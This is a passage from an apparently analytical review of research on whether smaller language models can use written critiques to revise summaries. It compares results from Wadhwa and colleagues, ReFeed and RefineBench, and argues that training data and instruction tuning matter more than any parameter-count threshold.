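With prompting alone, Llama 2 made twice as many summaries worse as it improved. After training, it improved more than it made worse, while Llama 3 did well without that training. The critics probably don't explain the difference between the two models, because Wadhwa and colleagues found that each trained Llama critic identified the same error as a human explanation 58% of the time.

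Their main results include direct refinement for GPT-4 and the trained Llama models, but not for the prompted Llama models. In one version of this baseline, MiniCheck still identified the faulty summaries, but the refiner rewrote them without a critique. Adding the critique raised the gain from 0.19 to 0.33 for the trained Llama 3 and from 0.47 to 0.53 for GPT-4. For the trained Llama 2, it raised the share of summaries improved from 7% to 13% but lowered the average gain from 0.22 to 0.15.

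There is indirect evidence that the critique mattered for the prompted Llama 3. Its gain was 0.19 when critiques only pointed to the faulty words, and 0.39 when they also explained the error and suggested a fix. Critiques from two general-purpose critic models, Shepherd and UltraCM, produced gains of only 0.09. The refiner was the same each time, so the differences must come from what the critiques contained.

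The weak point is that GPT-4 both wrote the corrections used to train the Llama models and rated the results, so its ratings may be biased towards text like its own. The results also varied with the type of summary. On a second set with summaries about four times as long, the prompted Llama 3 gained 0.19, while both versions of Llama 2 lost about 0.1.

*ReFeed* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1 8B to revise summaries for more than factual errors. An automatic evaluator listed the summary's factually wrong sentences, the important facts it left out, and the sentences that contained nothing important. The list of missing facts is the most relevant here, because most of the critiques the New York group collected from paid annotators were about coverage.

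Yun and colleagues tried each list separately and then all three together. They scored faithfulness (the percentage of sentences that are factually correct), completeness (the percentage of key facts included) and conciseness (the percentage of sentences that contain a key fact).

| What the 8-billion-parameter model received | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original summaries) | 78.0 | 46.4 | 76.4 |
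| Wrong sentences | 80.7 | 45.9 | 80.4 |
| Missing facts | 80.4 | 62.0 | 79.0 |
| Sentences with nothing important | 76.7 | 44.2 | 86.3 |
| All three lists | 80.1 | 56.0 | 83.6 |
| All three lists, after training | 82.7 | 60.0 | 83.4 |

The completeness of the prompted model's summaries rose by nearly 16 points when the prompt listed the missing facts and fell slightly when it listed other faults. Conciseness rose most when the prompt listed the sentences that contained nothing important. With these lists, much of the revision was already done, since a model given a missing fact only has to fit it in. A human critic might say only that the summary should explain why the couple broke up, leaving the model to find the reason in the post.

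Yun and colleagues don't report results for refinement without feedback in these comparisons. Each prompt also told the model which quality to think about, and that alone may have produced part of the gain. But when they repeated the test with lists from a better evaluator, based on a 70-billion-parameter model, completeness in the missing-facts condition rose from 62.0 to 66.2. The prompts were otherwise the same, so the model was using the lists themselves.

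They then trained the model on 7,700 examples of a 32-billion-parameter model reasoning about feedback, including whether the feedback was right. Training raised the average of the three scores from 73.2 to 75.3. The original summaries had averaged 66.9. Three postgraduate students who checked a sample of the summaries ranked the methods in the same order, with average scores of 66.9 for the originals, 72.5 for the prompted model and 76.7 for the trained one. In both sets of scores, prompting alone produced more than half of the total improvement.

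These results refute the claim that no model of this size can use a critique of a summary when prompted, though the prompted Llama 2 mostly couldn't.

### How much size still helps

Most of these studies test only one or two small models. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, including open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, without training any of them for the test. Its 1,000 problems include mathematics, other difficult academic questions, and essay questions from South Korean universities and the California bar exam. None of the problems come from a summarization dataset, so the results concern the use of critiques in general.

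Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and GPT-4.1 judged whether an answer met them. In guided refinement, the researchers told the model which criteria its last answer had missed and asked for a new version, up to four times. In self-refinement, the model could revise as many times but received no feedback. The table shows the percentage of problems on which the answer met every criterion.

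| Model | Parameters | First answer | Revised without feedback | Revised with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen 1.5B) | 1.5 billion | 0.5 | 0.2 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen 7B) | 7 billion | 2.6 | 1.6 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen 14B) | 14 billion | 5.8 | 5.2 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 30 billion | 20.9 | 19.3 | 89.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen 32B) | 32 billion | 6.2 | 3.7 | 57.6 |
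| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72 billion | 8.5 | 8.6 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 6.1 | 5.8 | 64.9 |

Even the smallest model improved with feedback, and none of these models improved noticeably without it. The four DeepSeek-R1 models in the table are small Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its much larger R1 model. Their scores with feedback rise steadily with size, from 22.7% to 57.6%, with no sign of a threshold. Llama 3.1 does much better with 70 billion parameters than with 8 billion, but slightly worse with 405 billion than with 70 billion.

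Lee and colleagues describe their results in a way that could lead to another claim of a size threshold. They write that smaller open models "cannot perform either self-refinement or guided refinement", although Llama 3.1 8B went from 1.4% to 30.1% with feedback. They also write that most open models with at least 70 billion parameters score above 90%, but in their main table only one open model does, the full DeepSeek-R1 at 91.4%. The 405-billion-parameter Llama scores about 25 points lower than the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3.

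The score is also all-or-nothing, a type of measure that Schaeffer and colleagues warned about. If an answer had to meet ten criteria, each with the same independent chance of success, a model that met each one 89% of the time would pass about 30% of the problems, and one that met each 96% of the time would pass about 70%. Those pass rates are close to the scores of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B with feedback. The larger model is still better, but the two differ less in how well they respond to each criticism than in their scores.

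Final scores also depend on how good the first answer was. Qwen3 met every criterion on 20.9% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 6.1% for the largest Llama, so it had less to correct. The gain from feedback is a fairer comparison, and Qwen3 still leads, with a gain of 68.7 points compared with 58.8 for the largest Llama.

Lee and colleagues also ran a test that separates finding a fault from fixing it. When they gave Llama 3.1 70B the full checklist at the start, without saying which criteria its answer had missed, its score after revision rose from 4.6% to 48.2%. The score of Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 31.3% to 75.8%. Both models could make many of the corrections once they had the criteria. This adds to the doubts about OpenAI's 2022 study, in which each model had to find its own faults.

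Larger models have a modest advantage in revising summaries. In Wadhwa and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 gained more than either Llama model. They judged by hand that it followed 92% of the points in its critiques, compared with 69% for the trained Llama 2 and 96% for the trained Llama 3. In Yun and colleagues' comparison, the prompted 32-billion-parameter model scored 2.4 points above the prompted 8-billion-parameter model and 0.8 points above the trained one. Yang and colleagues' 2026 experiments also suggest an advantage for larger models, since the size of the rewriting model mattered far more than the critic's. The evidence mostly supports the claim that small models use critiques less well, provided the models compared had similar training.

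### Why parameter counts from 2022 don't carry over

Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B are nearly the same size, yet when prompted with critiques, one made summaries worse and the other improved them. Differences in training can explain this result, but a threshold in parameter count cannot.

One difference is the amount of training text. Brown and colleagues trained every size of GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, while Meta reported about 2 trillion for Llama 2 and more than 15 trillion for Llama 3. Llama 3 8B was therefore trained on roughly 50 times as much text as Curie, the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, although it is only slightly larger.

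Training to follow instructions is another. T5-3B and T0-3B are the same size and share a design, but T0-3B was trained further on many tasks with written instructions, and it was generally the better editor in Liu and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI had also trained Curie to follow instructions, but newer models have had far more of this training, on larger and more varied datasets.

Small models now also learn from data produced by much larger ones. A small model's parameter count doesn't include the larger model. GPT-4 wrote the corrections that Wadhwa and colleagues used for training, and a 32-billion-parameter model generated the reasoning used to train Yun and colleagues' refiner. On RefineBench, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.8% with feedback, compared with 30.1% for the slightly larger Llama 3.1 8B.

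Parameter count has also become an ambiguous measure of model size. The GPT-3 models used all their parameters for every token, but Qwen3-30B-A3B stores 30 billion parameters and uses only about 3 billion of them for any one token, as the "A3B" in its name indicates. Its computation per token is therefore closer to that of a 3-billion-parameter model.

Newer models' success therefore doesn't show that Curie could have refined summaries in 2022. The prompted Llama 2 had more training text than Curie and still did badly, so Curie might well have failed with a prompt alone. Finetuning Curie would have been a better test of what a model its size could do. T5-3B, which is about as old as GPT-3 and has less than half of Curie's parameters, learned to follow corrections from 701 examples. The New York group finetuned Davinci to write summaries but didn't finetune a smaller model to use critiques.
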